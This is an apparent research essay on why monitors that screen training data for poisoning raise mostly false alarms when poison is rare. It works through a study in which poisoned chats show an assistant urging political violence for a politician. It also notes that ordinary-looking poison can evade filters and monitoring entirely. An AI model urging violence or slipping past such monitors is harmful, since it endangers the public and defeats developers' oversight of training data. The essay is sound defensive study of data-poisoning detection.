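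Even if the software detects every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful such software can be.

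Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its warnings were false. Detectors have improved slowly since then. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning methods for detecting intrusions still had false positive rates of around 1%.

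In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) extended the warning to machine learning in security generally. They describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it finds. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the fallacy in at least 17% of them. In their survey of the reviewed papers' authors, 77% of respondents agreed that it was common in the field.

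Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision, but they warn that it can mislead when attacks are more common in an experiment than in the real world, as they are in a high-rate test of a poisoning defence. For such cases they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score that combines all four kinds of correct and incorrect decisions. But this score also depends on the poison rate. For the detector in the table above, it is 0.88 when half the data is poisoned and 0.52 when 1% is. A more useful recommendation for rare poison is to discuss how much work the false alarms would create.

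### A monitor tested at three poison rates

Lamerton and Roger (2026) show in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that precision falls in practice. They mixed poisoned conversations with clean ones from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In the poisoned conversations, an assistant encourages users to take extreme action, such as political violence, to help a particular politician.

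The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random transcripts from each mixture on how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. This monitor was a pointwise detector, meaning it received one transcript at a time, and it had no description of the attack. The table shows the transcripts that received the top score.

| Poison rate | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned | Clean | Precision |
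|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The researchers lowered the poison rate by adding clean data while keeping the number of poison exposures near 48,000. An exposure is one pass of an example through training, so an example seen twice counts as two. Total exposures rose from roughly 384,000 to 768,000 and then to 1.5 million. This design separates the poison rate from the amount of poison the model sees. The model learned the planted behaviour in all three mixtures, but adding clean data made the monitor's alarms less reliable.

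The monitor always rated 100 transcripts, whatever the size of the full dataset, but the expected number of poisoned ones among them fell from 12.5 to about 3. Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned transcripts to find, while the monitor still gave the top score to two clean ones each time.

### Extrapolating to a poison rate of 0.1%

Lamerton and Roger did not test or calculate what would happen below 3.125%. The following extrapolation is not theirs. It pools the three samples and assumes that each contained the expected number of poisoned transcripts, or about 21.9 in total, along with 278.1 clean ones. The monitor gave the top score to nine poisoned and six clean transcripts, so its true positive rate was about 41% and its false positive rate about 2.2%. The formula then gives these predictions:

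| Poison rate | Predicted precision | Observed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | Not tested |
| 12.5% | 73% | 71% |
| 6.25% | 56% | 60% |
| 3.125% | 38% | 33% |
| 1% | 16% | Not tested |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | Not tested |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | Not tested |

The predictions are close to the observed values, as expected if the monitor's two error rates stayed the same. But both come from the same 15 flagged transcripts, so the match is not independent confirmation. At a poison rate of 0.1%, about 98% of the transcripts with the top score would be clean. In a test on an evenly mixed dataset, the same monitor would have had a precision of 95%.

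Sampling only 100 transcripts would also stop working at a poison rate of 0.1%. Such a sample has about a 10% chance of containing any poison, and only a 4% chance of containing a poisoned transcript that the monitor would flag. It would still produce about two false alarms on average. To have a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned transcript, the developer would have to run the monitor on roughly 7,300 transcripts.

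These figures are very uncertain because so few transcripts were flagged. The exact 95% confidence interval for precision is 29% to 96% at the highest poison rate, 15% to 95% at the middle one and 1% to 91% at the lowest. The observed decline could easily be due to chance. The formula is a stronger reason to expect precision to fall with the poison rate, and it applies to any monitor that scores transcripts separately.

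The pooled rates are uncertain too. If 9 of 22 poisoned and 6 of 278 clean transcripts received the top score, the true positive rate could plausibly be from 21% to 64%, and the false positive rate from 0.8% to 4.6%. At a 0.1% poison rate, precision would be 0.4% with the least favourable of these values and 7% with the most favourable, so most alarms would be false in either case.

For half of the alarms to be real at that poison rate, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.04%, assuming it still caught 41% of the poison. A test on fewer than 300 clean transcripts cannot show whether a monitor's rate is that low. Measuring a pointwise detector's false positive rate requires no poison, so a developer can run the detector on many thousands of clean examples. Those examples need to resemble the real dataset, because a filter's false positive rate can rise sharply on unusual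 data, as the word filter's did in *Insider Training*.

### When one example is enough

Lamerton and Roger respond well to concerns about precision, arguing that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation even at the lowest poison rate. A developer who finds one conversation in which an assistant helps plan political violence knows that something is wrong with the dataset and can trace the conversation's source before finding the rest of the poison.

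A flag alone cannot justify a full investigation, because clean data produces flags too. At a false positive rate of 2.2%, a sample of 100 clean transcripts has an 89% chance of containing at least one that receives the top score. If every flag started a full investigation, developers would investigate most clean datasets. The reply therefore depends on a reviewer who can read the flagged transcripts and recognise the poisoned ones.

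It also depends on scanning the whole dataset when poison is rare. Suppose the monitor rates one million examples, and a reviewer reads those with the top score in random order, spending two minutes on each. The table uses the pooled error rates and assumes the monitor flags the expected number of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples in the million | Poisoned examples flagged | False alarms | Flags to read for a 95% chance of finding poison | Reading time |
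|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 411 | 21,600 | 160 | 5 hours |
| 250 | 103 | 21,600 | 620 | 21 hours |
| 100 | 41 | 21,600 | 1,500 | 51 hours |
| 10 | 4 | 21,600 | 11,400 | 380 hours |

The reply holds up well in the first row, where the poison rate is 0.1%. Precision is below 2%, but one reviewer can expect to find a poisoned example within a working day. Reading all the flagged examples would take about 18 weeks, but that is unnecessary if one discovery is enough. With ten poisoned examples, the reviewer would have to read more than half of the flags. A monitor with a finer scale could shorten the work by ranking the most suspicious examples first. A five-point scale leaves about 22,000 tied at the top.

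Most training datasets will contain no poison, so the reviewer will usually find none. If the reviewer reads 160 flagged examples and finds no poison, the developer can be fairly confident that the dataset does not contain 1,000 poisoned examples of this kind, but it could still contain 100. The developer therefore has to decide in advance the smallest amount of poison that would matter, because that determines when the reviewer can stop.

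Reviewers may also become less reliable as poison gets rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one but were no worse at telling targets from other items. In some earlier experiments, making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to 30–40% or higher.

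This evidence comes from images, not transcripts, and the small studies reported larger effects than the large ones, which may be a sign of publication bias. A blatant call for violence is also hard to overlook. If reviewers did miss 40% of the poison, the number of flags to read in the first row would rise from 160 to about 265. That is still manageable, but a test in which half of the transcripts are poisoned could overstate how well people review a queue in which 2% are. In the same research, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people readier to report rare ones afterwards. A developer could try the same by occasionally giving reviewers a batch with many known poisoned examples.

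The reply fails if the poison looks ordinary, because a reviewer who opened a poisoned example would see nothing wrong. The poison looked ordinary in the attack by Draganov and colleagues and in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), where most of the filter configurations tested caught none of it. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that attackers may be able to craft data that evades monitoring entirely.

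Some developers look for bad datasets instead of bad examples, so the base rate that matters is the share of datasets that are malicious. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI auditor that judges whole fine-tuning jobs, with tools to inspect the training data and question the model. It caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, only about 5% of the jobs it flags will be malicious, however heavily each malicious dataset is poisoned.

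### Deleting flagged examples without review

False alarms are less of a problem when a filter deletes what it flags. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for image-text datasets. Across 19 combinations of attack and training setting, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next table compares it with deleting everything the monitor gave the top score, for a million examples with a poison rate of 0.1%. It assumes both sets of error rates hold at that poison rate.

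| | TraceGuard | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples deleted | 984 | 411 |
| Clean examples deleted | 54,000 | 21,600 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Poisoned examples left | 16 | 589 |

TraceGuard and the monitor have almost the same precision, but TraceGuard would leave far less poison behind. A backdoor that needs 250 examples would survive filtering by the monitor but not by TraceGuard. Precision is therefore a poor guide for a developer who deletes flagged examples automatically. The true positive rate shows how much poison will remain. The false positive rate shows how much clean data the developer will lose, and that amount is about the same at any low poison rate.

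It is safer to assume that error rates carry over to rare poison for the monitor than for TraceGuard. TraceGuard compares each example with others in the dataset and adjusts how much it removes, so its error rates could change when poison is rare. Li and colleagues also report that it removed data from datasets that contained no poison.

The harm from deletion also depends on which clean examples it removes. A monitor that looks for concerning conversations is likely to flag many of the examples that train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Deleting 2% of the clean data could then remove a much larger share of the safety training data.
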